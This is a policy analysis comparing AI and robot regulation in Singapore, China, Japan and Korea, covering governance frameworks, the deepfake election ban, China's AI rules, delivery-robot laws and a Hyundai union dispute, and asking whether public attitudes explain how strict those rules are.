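Singapore's approach is based on three voluntary guides, each called a Model AI Governance Framework. One covers traditional AI, which makes predictions from past data, another covers generative AI, and the third covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the first guide in January 2019. IMDA both regulates and promotes the technology and media industries. The agencies offered the guide as a ready-to-use tool for organisations deploying AI at scale, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework for public consultation* (2019). A second edition followed a year later. The guide's main principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and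 that AI systems should put people first. For example, a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications could consult the guide on how closely staff should check the system and what to tell applicants.

AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) covers nine subjects, including training data, incident reporting, outside testing and ways to show where content came from. Much of it lists issues for governments and the industry to work out. It suggests that AI developers and the companies using their models could divide responsibility as cloud providers and their customers already do, and that developers could publish safety information resembling a food label. It also raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which would compensate people for harm without requiring proof of who caused it.

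IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to limit what an agent can reach, name the people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. A shop that lets an agent update its customer database might require a person to approve any deletion or any payment above a set amount. The latest version, from May 2026, also recommends tracking how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves everything within a second has probably stopped checking.

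Companies can ignore all of this without penalty, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If the shop's agent leaked customers' addresses, the Personal Data Protection Act would apply whether or not the shop had followed the guide.

Testing works similarly. Companies can use the AI Verify toolkit to check whether an AI system's results are fair and robust. The government also has an AI Safety Institute that evaluates models for risks. In June 2026, Singapore began a voluntary "nutrition label" for AI apps (Goh, 2026, *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*).

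### Singapore's binding exceptions

In October 2025 Andre Low, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked how the government planned to regulate AI agents that act unpredictably. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) answered that general laws on personal data, workplace fairness and broadcasting already covered many AI risks, and that healthcare, finance and the legal sector had their own guidelines. It said targeted laws dealt with specific risks, and gave the ban on election deepfakes as its main example.

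Parliament passed the ban in October 2024, and it took effect the following January, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). The minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, explained its scope to parliament. According to Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, the law prohibits content that meets four conditions:

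- It is, or includes, online election advertising.
- Someone has generated or altered it digitally.
- It shows a candidate saying or doing something the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

During an election campaign in Singapore, it is illegal to publicly post a convincing fake recording of a candidate, such as one promising to raise taxes. A cartoon of the same promise is legal, and so is sending the recording only to family. The ban covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, and applies only from the formal calling of the election until polls close. A social media company that ignores an order to remove a fake faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and candidates who lie about whether a recording is genuine can lose their seats.

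In *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo told members that the government had considered a temporary ban on all political deepfakes, much like Korea's ban on AI-generated campaign videos in the 90 days before an election. It chose the narrower rule to suit Singapore's circumstances.

Singapore also had strong powers over online speech before it had any rules on deepfakes. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets ministers order people to publish corrections or take down false statements when they judge this to be in the public interest. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* explains that the government wanted a more specific tool for fakes of candidates. Singapore is therefore lenient mainly toward companies that build and use AI. It has been much more willing to pass binding laws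 about false content, as China also does.

### Did Singaporeans' attitudes lead to voluntary guidance?

Public opinion could have influenced Singapore's first AI framework, though the timing only just allows it. The framework came out nine months before Pew began the poll that found most Singaporeans positive about AI. Opinion was probably favourable earlier in 2019 as well, but nobody seems to have measured it.

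Singapore's official reasons for its approach are innovation and trust. The AI Verify Foundation's executive summary says that a trusted ecosystem "helps people embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "practical and balanced approach" that combines guardrails with space for innovation. The executive summaries of the 2024 and 2026 frameworks cite no opinion polls. Like Japan's Cabinet and Korea's science ministry, the Singaporean government treats public trust mainly as something safeguards should produce so that people will use AI.

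Comfort does come up once, in remarks Teo made in January 2026 about where to use AI agents. Teo said companies should begin with "things that people feel quite comfortable about", where the risk is low, and that people should still be able to deal with a human if they wish, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). This links comfort directly to policy, but only on which tasks to automate first. Teo did not argue that Singapore could do without binding rules because its people were at ease.

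Trust in government better explains how attitudes might matter. Singaporeans are much more nervous about AI than the Chinese, yet in the 2025 Ipsos poll they had more trust in their government to regulate it than any other public did. People who expect officials to step in when necessary have less reason to demand a law now, which would explain how a nervous public can accept voluntary guidance.

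Public trust in the government probably doesn't explain why Singapore chose voluntary guidelines for AI, because trust would have made a strict law just as easy to pass. Japan's government also chose voluntary guidelines, although far fewer people there trusted it on AI. Trust may still have saved Singapore's government from having to defend its choice.

### Whom Singapore consulted

Singapore has consulted widely on its frameworks, but mostly with people who build or use AI. The government released the 2019 edition of its model framework for public consultation. It also had an 11-member Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which included company leaders and advocates of social and consumer interests, according to IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020). The second edition drew on the experience of organisations that had adopted AI and on feedback from expert groups at the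 European Commission and the OECD, according to PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*.

Later consultations followed the same pattern. IMDA held a two-month public consultation on the generative AI framework in early 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore expands its AI governance approach to include generative AI* (2024). IMDA took feedback from government agencies and private organisations for the agent framework, then revised it after hearing from more than 60 companies. The revised version includes case studies from companies such as Google, Tencent and the Singaporean bank OCBC. When the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) consulted on securing AI agents in late 2025, it invited contributions from "the AI and cybersecurity community".

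Consulting mostly companies is a sensible way to write a manual, since they know which instructions they can follow, but it is a poor way to find out whether the public would prefer a law. Someone rejected for a job by an AI system could in principle have answered the 2019 or 2024 consultation, but officials later turned mostly to the companies that run such systems.

### The poll behind the deepfake ban

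Officials did cite public opinion when they asked for a binding rule. Teo told parliament that more than six in ten Singaporeans were worried about how deepfakes might affect the next election. The figure came from Verian, a private research company.

The poll was a small part of Teo's argument. She spent more time on events abroad, including a fake recording of President Joe Biden discouraging people from voting in New Hampshire and one of a Slovak politician just before an election. She also played a deepfake of herself that one person had made in an hour. The government already had a bill by then, so the poll may have helped to present the decision more than to make it.

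Verian's headline finding was that three-quarters of Singaporeans were concerned about deepfakes in scams. Fewer were concerned about election deepfakes, yet the new law does nothing about scams. Teo said that another law, the Online Criminal Harms Act, already let the authorities act against deepfake scams. Even so, a government guided mainly by the poll would have had more reason to start with scams than with elections, where politicians themselves are the victims.

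The poll also conflicts with the popular claim that public comfort with AI leads to light rules. Singaporean officials cited people's worries to support their binding rule on AI, and they did not need public enthusiasm to justify their voluntary rules.

### Pressure for stronger rules in Singapore

Singapore's government became less satisfied with voluntary safeguards during 2026. In September, Teo wrote that AI would in time need arrangements like those for civil aviation, because "trust is an essential requirement" for a technology that people rely on (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison suggests binding rules rather than guidance, since passengers' confidence rests on airlines being required to maintain their aircraft. But Teo did not propose an AI law, and said that the safeguards for advanced AI needed more research and testing.

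In October Teo called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient. Malicious users can bypass content filters and identity checks by switching to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Days later the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

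An AI agent's hack of an Australian government system in June prompted some of this. At least three members of parliament asked what Singapore was doing about the risk, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). They may have been passing on their constituents' fears or acting on their own, but as in Japan, the pressure grew after an attack and not after any known change in the polls. In November, Singapore's government was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

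### China's binding rules

China has no single AI law. Its main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content. Since 2022, the CAC and other agencies have introduced rules for one kind of AI at a time, and the five main sets are all in force.

| Rules on | In force since | Main duties of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personal recommendations, avoid unfair price differences, and protect minors, older people and workers managed by algorithms |
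| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other AI-made media) | January 2023 | Check users' identities, tell users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice, and label content that could mislead |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data, get consent to train on personal information, and prevent banned content |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Put visible labels or embedded markers on AI-made text, images, audio and video |
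| Humanlike AI services | July 2026 | Remind users that the bot is not a person, make them take breaks, check their ages, and refuse minors intimate virtual relationships |

China also requires companies to register AI services before launch if regulators think the services could shape public opinion or mobilise society, according to Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026). Chee notes that China uses non-binding technical standards too, which are a form of soft law. Rules added in March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and some projects that could affect people's behaviour, emotions or health need an expert review, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

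The authorities enforce these rules on a large scale. In September 2026 the CAC announced that officials had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps in a national campaign against AI misuse, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Targets included false information, impersonation of real people and sexual content harmful to minors. Local authorities have some freedom in how they enforce the rules. Beijing told platforms to upgrade the systems that detect banned material, while Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves and published material about AI risks. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher enforcement to the labelling duty and new rules for particular sectors.

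Xinhua is a state news agency and the figures come from the regulator, so they are better evidence of effort than of success. The number of deleted posts doesn't show how many deepfakes remained or how much of the deleted material was harmful.

### Control of information

Chinese officials say the measures on humanlike AI aim to promote healthy development and regulated use and to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions risks including information security and users' emotional dependence. Korea's science ministry also cites sound development, and Singapore's ministry also cites protecting users.

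China's rules differ in their concern with political speech. Its generative AI rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could subvert state power or that endangers national security and interests, along with terrorist content, pornography and false information. The registration duty reflects the same concern, since a company has to register a service if it could affect what people think or whether they act together. Korea instead places extra duties on AI that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Software that reads X-rays inside a hospital can do more physical harm than a public chatbot that writes poems, but the chatbot is more likely to need registration in China.

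This explains why China's rules began with news feeds and deepfakes and reached companion bots only in 2026, and why the government needed the rules to be binding. A company that wants to sell reliable AI has its own reasons to follow good guidance on testing, but it has little commercial reason to block a banned subject that its chatbot's users want to discuss. The state would have had to compel companies to censor AI whether or not the public was worried about the technology.

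Some of China's AI rules, such as the one that stops chatbots criticising the Communist Party, protect the government. They are not AI safety regulation in the ordinary sense, unlike rules that prevent harm by protecting children from sexual chatbots. Without the political rules, the gap between China and Singapore would be smaller, but China would still be much stricter because it makes labels, age checks and consent for face-swapping compulsory.

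### What comment periods changed

China's regulators publish draft rules for public comment, which gives people a way to influence the final rules. In April 2023, the CAC gave people a month to comment on its draft generative AI rules. The final version, published in July, was looser. The draft had required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee, but the final rules only require companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate. They also exempt AI that companies develop or use without offering it to the public in China.

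China also narrowed its rules on humanlike AI after public comment. The draft, open for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, covered products that simulate human personalities and emotions, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The final version left out customer service bots and productivity tools and covers only services that offer sustained emotional interaction, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, a short item on a consultancy's website.

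The rules changed in the months around consultation, perhaps because of it, and both times the changes helped companies. Businesses may have sent the best arguments, or economic officials may have pressed for room for the industry to grow, since China's economic planning agency signed both final versions. The CAC does not normally publish the comments it receives, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Ordinary users, most of whom want AI regulated, had little reason to ask for either change.

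### Public anger in China

The influence of public opinion on China's rules is clearer after scandals. In 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became hugely popular within days, and users then discovered that its terms gave the company sweeping rights over their photographs. The industry ministry summoned the app's owner. The deep synthesis rules, which regulators completed three years later, require anyone who edits a person's face or voice to get that person's separate consent.

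Delivery riders are the stronger case. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery platforms' algorithms kept cutting the time riders were allowed for each delivery. The limit for three kilometres fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018, and riders ran red lights to meet it. The article spread widely, and within a day or so the two largest platforms promised changes. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies that manage workers by algorithm to protect their pay, rest and holidays, and to improve how they assign orders and set working hours. This provision suggests that the regulator was concerned with more than political content.

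Even here, the anger shaped only one of more than thirty articles. Regulators were already tightening control over China's technology companies and would probably have written rules for algorithms without the anger over the riders. The public seems to have influenced what the rules protect, but there is no sign that it influenced whether they would be binding.

Chinese censors also affect which complaints grow into scandals. Criticism of delivery companies spread freely in 2020, while censors have removed posts about self-driving crashes. Regulators therefore mostly see the public anger that the state allows.

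### What the comparison shows

The publics of Singapore and China both approve of AI, but China regulates it more strictly. Public comfort doesn't explain this difference, because people in China are more excited about AI than Singaporeans, less nervous about it and more willing to trust it. Doubts about Chinese surveys weaken this argument, but they would reverse it only if people in China were much more afraid of AI than they tell pollsters.

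The mismatch between public attitudes and regulation is sharper for companion chatbots. Folk and colleagues found that Chinese adults were more positive about them than Americans were, yet China now has some of the world's strictest rules on them. The chatbots' popularity may be one reason for the rules, because a product that many people enjoy for hours a day can make many of them dependent on it. Governments usually regulate alcohol and gambling even though many citizens like them, so public approval of a product does not necessarily lead to light regulation.

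Attitudes may still have had some influence. Without high trust in government, Singapore's officials might have faced louder demands for a law, and without the delivery riders' story, China's algorithm rules might not have covered work. Causation could also run the other way in China, since strict rules may make people more comfortable with AI. Two countries are a small sample, even if they are unusually well matched. But China has strict rules despite a public that likes AI, so public approval alone is not enough to produce light ones.

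## Are safety rules for physical robots looser where people are comfortable with robots?

Safety rules for delivery robots, the easiest robots to compare, are not looser where people are comfortable with robots. Japan limits these robots to 6 km/h on pavements, while Korea allows up to 15 km/h and the US state of Pennsylvania about 19 km/h. Officials in Japan and Korea justified their rules by citing successful trials, labour shortages and the needs of industry, not public fondness for robots.

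Rules for physical robots test the popular claim most directly, because they govern the same machines that people form opinions about. If comfort leads to light rules, Japan and Korea should let robots move faster, or operate with fewer checks, than America and Europe do. The robot studies did not find the Japanese consistently more comfortable with robots than other people, so the comparison tests whether Japan's rules match its reputation rather than its people's actual attitudes.

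### Delivery robots on pavements

Japan's parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in April 2022, and the change took effect a year later. The *Outline of the Revised Road Traffic Act*, on the website of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), describes a new legal category, the "remotely operated small vehicle". Such a robot may be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, like an electric wheelchair. It must be unable to exceed 6 km/h and must have an emergency stop button that is easy to reach from the front or back. It uses the same parts of the road as pedestrians and must give way to them.

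Operators do not need a permit, but they must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. In their guide, Osaka Prefectural Police ask for notice at least a week ahead, with documents such as proof that the robot has passed a safety review by an industry body. The best-known such body is the Robot Delivery Association. The reviews apply standards that the industry wrote, so a binding law relies partly on soft law. Police officers can stop or move a robot, and the commission can bar an operator who has broken the law from using it until the operator corrects the violation.

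Someone must also be able to drive the robot remotely. Shimane Prefectural Police (2024) told officers in a circular that the operator must be able to steer, reverse and change speed, so a remote stop button is not enough. One operator can watch up to four robots, and companies have tested ten, according to METI's May 2026 progress report on delivery robots. By then nine companies had passed the Robot Delivery Association's review.

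Amendments to two Korean laws took effect in late 2023. The Road Traffic Act now lets outdoor robots use pavements, and the Intelligent Robots Act sets the conditions. Asia Business Daily's *Robots Want to Work More* compared the first change to admitting robots to society and the second to giving them social obligations.

In South Korea, a certified robot counts as a pedestrian, so it may not jaywalk or cross on a red light, according to Daum's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*. It may weigh up to 500 kg, and its operator must have insurance. It can be at most 80 cm wide, and its speed limit is between 5 and 15 km/h depending on its weight, according to GCA Global's *The utilization of outdoor mobile robots for delivery* (2023).

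A robot must pass all 16 tests to be certified, including speed control, obstacle detection and crossing a road, according to Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*. In August 2024, Dilly, a robot from the company that runs the food delivery app Baemin, became only the sixth to pass, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. The version of the Act that the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources has administered since October 2025 keeps the certificates and compulsory insurance, and includes an article on revoking certificates.

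Pennsylvania's 2020 law on "personal delivery devices" gives an outside measure of how loose these rules are.

| | Japan | Korea | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed on pavements | 6 km/h | 5 to 15 km/h, depending on weight | About 19 km/h |
| Main limit on size or weight | 120 × 70 × 120 cm | 80 cm wide, 500 kg | About 250 kg, unloaded |
| Insurance | Not among the national criteria | Compulsory | At least $100,000 |

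The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a robot of a given weight has about six times as much energy at 15 km/h as at 6 km/h, and about ten times as much at 19 km/h. By this measure, Japan's rules are the strictest of the three and Pennsylvania's the loosest. Korea is stricter than Japan about proof of safety. A robot in Korea needs a certificate from a government-designated body, while an operator in Japan only has to notify the authorities and attach documents.

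Russia's rules are looser than Japan's too. In September 2026 its government approved a three-year trial in 34 regions, with speed limits of 10 km/h in pedestrian zones, 6 km/h when crossing a road and 25 km/h on cycle paths, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Japan has the lowest pavement limit of the four, so it is unlikely that the public's supposed love of robots loosened its rules.

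### Trials before laws

Japan tested robots in public for almost twenty years before it changed the law. In 2003 the government approved the first special zone (*tokku*) for robot trials, in Fukuoka Prefecture. In these zones, the national government relaxes particular rules so that a city, company or university can try something the law would otherwise hinder. Similar zones later opened elsewhere, including Tsukuba, a science city near Tokyo.

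Weng, Sugahara and colleagues (2015), in *Intersection of "Tokku" Special Zone, Robots, and the Law*, studied Waseda University's tests of two-legged robots in Fukuoka between 2004 and 2007. Road traffic law caused difficulties because it did not account for walking machines, which are neither pedestrians nor ordinary vehicles. They also examined privacy and safety, and saw special zones as a way to discover such conflicts before robots became common.

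The zones confined robot experiments to particular places and conditions, though they may make Japan look relaxed about robots. A company that wants to test a robot outside the 2023 limits still needs a road-use permit from the police.

The police based their case for the 2023 rules mainly on the trials. Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) explained in a circular that the trials had shown small, slow robots could travel as pedestrians do if operators took certain precautions, so a general ban was unnecessary. Officers still needed to know who was operating a robot and from where, because the operator would not be beside it.

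Korea also ran trials first, using a "regulatory sandbox" that exempts chosen projects from particular rules. Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service* (2022) describes conditions that included having staff accompany the robot, taking out insurance and stopping immediately after an accident with a pedestrian. A police official said that the trials, which began in 2019, had caused no accidents, according to *Avoiding obstacles and slowing down with AI eyes*, an article on the website of the robot maker ROBOTIS.

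ETNews' *Proposed amendments to Road Traffic Act and Intelligent Robot Act* presented Korea's 2022 bills as the latest step in easing regulation for makers of self-driving robots. The change loosened the rules, but it replaced case-by-case exemptions with permanent safety tests.

### Japan's slow move to faster robots

METI wants faster delivery robots. A METI working group (2025) observed that other countries were ahead of Japan in testing them and writing rules. For example, according to the Japan Transport and Tourism Research Institute, Clevon runs robots at 25 km/h on public roads in Lithuania, and Nuro runs them at up to 40 km/h in the United States. The working group proposed robots that would travel at 20 km/h on the left of the road, some of them up to 2.5 metres long. It called the proposal a hypothesis to be refined through trials.

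Three companies then planned trials at no more than 8 or 9 km/h. A Toyota company ran its robot in a mountain town on a road closed to other traffic. Panasonic's robot used both road and pavement, slowing down on the pavement, and halved delivery times compared with a slow robot. Rakuten never ran its planned trial in central Tokyo because talks with regulators took too long, according to PwC Consulting (2026), which supported the trials for METI.

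PwC also surveyed 874 people online in December 2025 and showed them computer animations of robots overtaking pedestrians and stopping suddenly. About 60% would welcome delivery robots in their area, but only about 30% felt that the robots were safe. Respondents worried most about the robots' speed, how close they came to people and when they slowed down.

About 80% of people who already knew about delivery robots welcomed them, compared with about half of the others. PwC concluded that more trials and publicity would increase acceptance, but people who like robots may also be more likely to notice news about them. The sample is a poor guide to the countryside, where driver shortages are most serious, because 194 of the 218 respondents in the "regional" trial areas lived in Minami-Osawa, a suburb in western Tokyo.

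This survey is the clearest case of Japanese officials using attitudes to robots to design rules for them, and it points towards caution. Among the faster robots, PwC suggested starting with the smaller ones and basing their rules on those for mopeds or electric scooters. It also recommended lights and sounds to signal what a robot is about to do. Organisations for blind and deaf people had asked for such signals, including one standard warning sound for all manufacturers.

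METI lists social acceptance, along with cost, as an obstacle to wider use of the robots, so it evidently does not rely on the public liking them. It promotes them for practical reasons. In a 2025 presentation, its logistics office cited a shortage of about 240,000 drivers and about nine million people who have trouble getting to food shops. According to the minutes of its May 2026 council meeting, an official gave labour shortages and uncertain international conditions as reasons for more automation.

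The government's new strategy for AI-controlled robots has the same emphasis. The government aims to win more than 30% of the world market by 2040, worth 20 trillion yen. It also promises to consider safety certification that covers privacy and security, which could make the rules stricter.

In Japan, affection for robots has led to a private, voluntary scheme that governs hospitality, not safety. Shops in the Robot Friendly sticker scheme, which Gray studied, decide in advance whether to admit customers' companion robots. The scheme began because owners hesitated to take their robots out, unsure whether other people would welcome them.

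### Care robots and humanoids

The main safety standard for care robots, ISO 13482, is the same in Japan and Europe. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2014 for personal-care robots that work close to people or touch them. It covers three types: mobile robots that do tasks such as fetching objects, devices that support a person's body, and machines that carry people. It excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h.

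Under ISO 13482, a manufacturer has to identify hazards, such as a robot trapping someone's fingers, and estimate the risk of each. It should then reduce the risk through design if possible, before using guards or warnings. Japan's government funded research and testing for robots covered by the standard, and Panasonic's bed that converts into a wheelchair was one of the first certified products.

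Companies do not have to follow ISO 13482, but the European Union accepts it as evidence that a robot meets EU machinery law. A Japanese company that builds a care robot to the standard therefore works to much the same requirements as a European one. Japan could still enforce safety rules less strictly, but its support for the standard seems better explained by a wish to export care robots than by a belief that they pose no danger.

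China has governed humanoid robots mostly through standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for such standards in 2023, and in 2026 a committee under the ministry released a national framework that covers components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. In 2024 industry organisations in Shanghai issued voluntary guidelines, which include protecting human dignity. Chinese standards are voluntary unless the state makes them compulsory, so most of these rules have not been legally binding so far.

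China is stricter about companion chatbots than about humanoid robots, even though a heavy robot can injure someone by falling over. The state's concern with information would explain this, since a robot sorting parts in a factory has little influence on public opinion.

### Patrol robots in Singapore

In September 2021 the Singapore government tested two patrol robots called Xavier for three weeks in Toa Payoh, a busy public housing area. The robots used cameras to detect smoking in prohibited areas, improperly parked bicycles and gatherings that broke Covid-19 limits. They displayed messages and alerted officers, who decided what to do.

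Some residents and digital rights activists objected to the robots as another form of surveillance. Others were unconcerned, and no survey shows which view was more common.

The trial led to more robots and apparently no new limits on them. In 2023 the police announced that they would gradually deploy more patrol robots, after using them at Changi Airport. The robots' critics could not appeal to Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, which restricts what companies can do with people's data, because it does not apply to government agencies. Separate rules govern how agencies handle data.

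### What happened after accidents

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Korea's South Gyeongsang province crushed a man to death while he was checking its sensor. New certification rules took effect on schedule ten days later, but they covered outdoor mobile robots and would not have prevented his death.

In February 2025 a humanoid robot lurched towards spectators at a festival in Tianjin, China, and staff pulled it away. China's national framework for humanoid standards followed a year later, but a government ministry had called for standards before the incident.

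A government can act quickly when machines on pavements injure people. Singapore banned electric scooters from footpaths in November 2019, after a series of collisions that included the death of an elderly cyclist. The scooters were popular, particularly with food delivery riders, who protested against the ban. Delivery robots have caused no comparable series of injuries in East Asia, so nobody knows how comfortable people would remain with them after one, or whether that comfort would delay a ban.

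### Humanoid robots in Korean car plants

The most serious protest against robots in the four countries was about jobs. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group announced that Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, would start sorting parts at the group's factory in the US state of Georgia in 2028 and might assemble parts from about 2030. Hyundai has set no date for using Atlas in its Korean plants, but the union there said the same month that no such robot could enter without its agreement.

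In June the union voted to authorise a strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, reports 92% in favour, while a report on the Chinese site Sina (2026) gives 87% of nearly 40,000 members. The 92% figure may count only those who voted. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, describes the strike threat as a way to win job protection before the robots arrive.

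Hyundai workers left each shift two hours early from 13 to 15 July, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The main disputes were over pay, bonuses and the union's wish to raise the retirement age from 60 to 65. The union also wanted fixed monthly pay for some workers because it feared robots would cut overtime before they cut jobs. Hyundai said the union's demands were about pay and working conditions and had nothing to do with humanoid robots, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

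The two sides settled in August, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026). No safety rule or robot law appears to have changed as a result. The union had not asked for such a change, since it wanted the right to negotiate before Hyundai introduced the robots, not a permanent ban. Korean labour law had already moved in the union's favour. Since March 2026, an amendment has allowed workers to strike over management decisions that affect their working conditions. Parliament passed it in August 2025, months before Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas.

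Lee and Šabanović did not ask car workers whether a robot should share their production line, so given the strike, their study is also limited evidence about Korean comfort with robots.

Unions have few official ways to raise such concerns. In *The East Asian Robotics Boom* (2025), a report for Sweden's engineering academy, IVA, Hyejin Kim and Erik Mobrand write that governments in the region promote robots largely without considering the social costs, and do not consult unions systematically. They expect that in Japan and Korea robots may first replace foreign workers, who would be sent home with little political effect. Hyundai's union members, by contrast, are citizens who can vote and have enough bargaining power to stop production, which helps explain why the first big dispute over humanoid robots happened in their plants.

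## Do attitudes or other causes better explain the differences in regulation?

Attitudes explain the differences poorly. China and Korea, whose people are the most excited about AI, have the most binding AI rules, and Japan, whose people are the least excited, has some of the lightest. Under the popular claim, more excited countries would have lighter rules. But four countries are too few to show that excitement leads to strict rules, and the pattern disappears when the United States and the European Union are included. Party control explains much of China's approach and a long campaign for an industry law explains much of Korea's, but no single cause fits all four countries.

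### Ranking the four countries

The four countries are easy to rank by excitement because Ipsos asked the same question in each of them in 2026, but ranking their rules takes judgement. The ranking below covers only general rules for AI, not those for vehicles and delivery robots. It is based on whether the rules create legal duties, whether the state can enforce them with fines, orders or licences, and whether it is enforcing them now.

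| Country | Excited about AI products | Rank by binding rules | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 1 | Legal duties, penalties and active enforcement |
| Korea | 74% | 2 | Legal duties and penalties, but a grace period suspends most enforcement |
| Singapore | 61% | 3, tied | Voluntary frameworks, with fines only under narrower laws |
| Japan | 47% | 3, tied | A general AI law without penalties, plus voluntary guidelines |

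Singapore and Japan tie because Japan has the broader law and Singapore has the one with penalties.

Other comparisons support most of this order. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* gives illustrative scores for legal force on a scale of 1 to 5, with a 5 for Korea's Act and a 2 for Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed rules for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots). They counted two binding instruments out of five in Korea, three out of 13 in Singapore and none out of five in Japan. They did not include China.

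If excitement had nothing to do with rules, every ranking of the four countries by how binding their rules are would be equally likely. The most excited country would have a one in four chance of having the most binding rules, and if it did, the next most excited country would have a one in three chance of coming second. The chance of both is one in twelve, or about 8%, however Singapore and Japan rank.

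This match is weak evidence of a link between attitudes and regulation. If the reverse order, with Japan first and Singapore second, would have been just as striking, the probability of such a result by chance doubles to one in six. The match also depends on which attitude is measured. Singapore ranks ahead of Korea on willingness to trust AI, so second place no longer matches. China's lead over Korea in regulation depends on counting enforcement, because Korea has a single AI law and China does not.

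The popular claim fits the evidence better if "comfortable" means "not nervous". The Japanese were the least nervous of the four publics in 2026, and Japan has light rules. But Singaporeans were the most nervous, and Singapore's general rules are voluntary too.

### Why four countries cannot settle the cause

At least six causes could explain why the rules differ, and with only four countries to compare, several combinations of those causes would fit equally well. Even a perfect match between two rankings of the countries, such as by public attitudes and by regulation, would be weak evidence. Four countries can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve.

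The four governments also watch one another and the rest of the world, so their choices are not independent. Japan's study group compared its plans with European and American legislation, and Korean lawmakers could use the EU's law as a model.

The ranking could soon change without any change in attitudes. If Japan's parliament passes the government's bill on highly capable AI, Japan will move ahead of Singapore. If Korea's ministry extends its grace period for years, Korea's rules will not be binding in practice.

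### The United States and the European Union

Americans and Western Europeans are less enthusiastic about AI than the Japanese. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans and 38% of Western Europeans said AI products excited them, compared with 51% across all 32 countries (Malay Mail, 2026). Americans worry about work in particular. Stanford HAI reports that 64% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and only 5% expect more.

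As of August 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, although many states had binding rules for particular uses. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Western Europe is not the same as the EU, but the comparison still shows that two wary publics can live under very different rules.

These cases include every combination of more or less excited publics and binding or light regulation. The publics in China, Korea, and Singapore are excited, but China and Korea have binding rules while Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance. The EU has a wary public and binding rules, while the United States and Japan have less excited publics and light rules.

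American policy is harder to explain by public opinion. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans expect federal AI regulation not to go far enough, while 27% expect it to go too far. The first view was more common in all 50 states. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation by companies, and judged the American approach the least consistent with public preferences and the EU's the most consistent.

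American AI policy changed with the presidency, far faster than public opinion could have shifted. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term.

### Industrial competition

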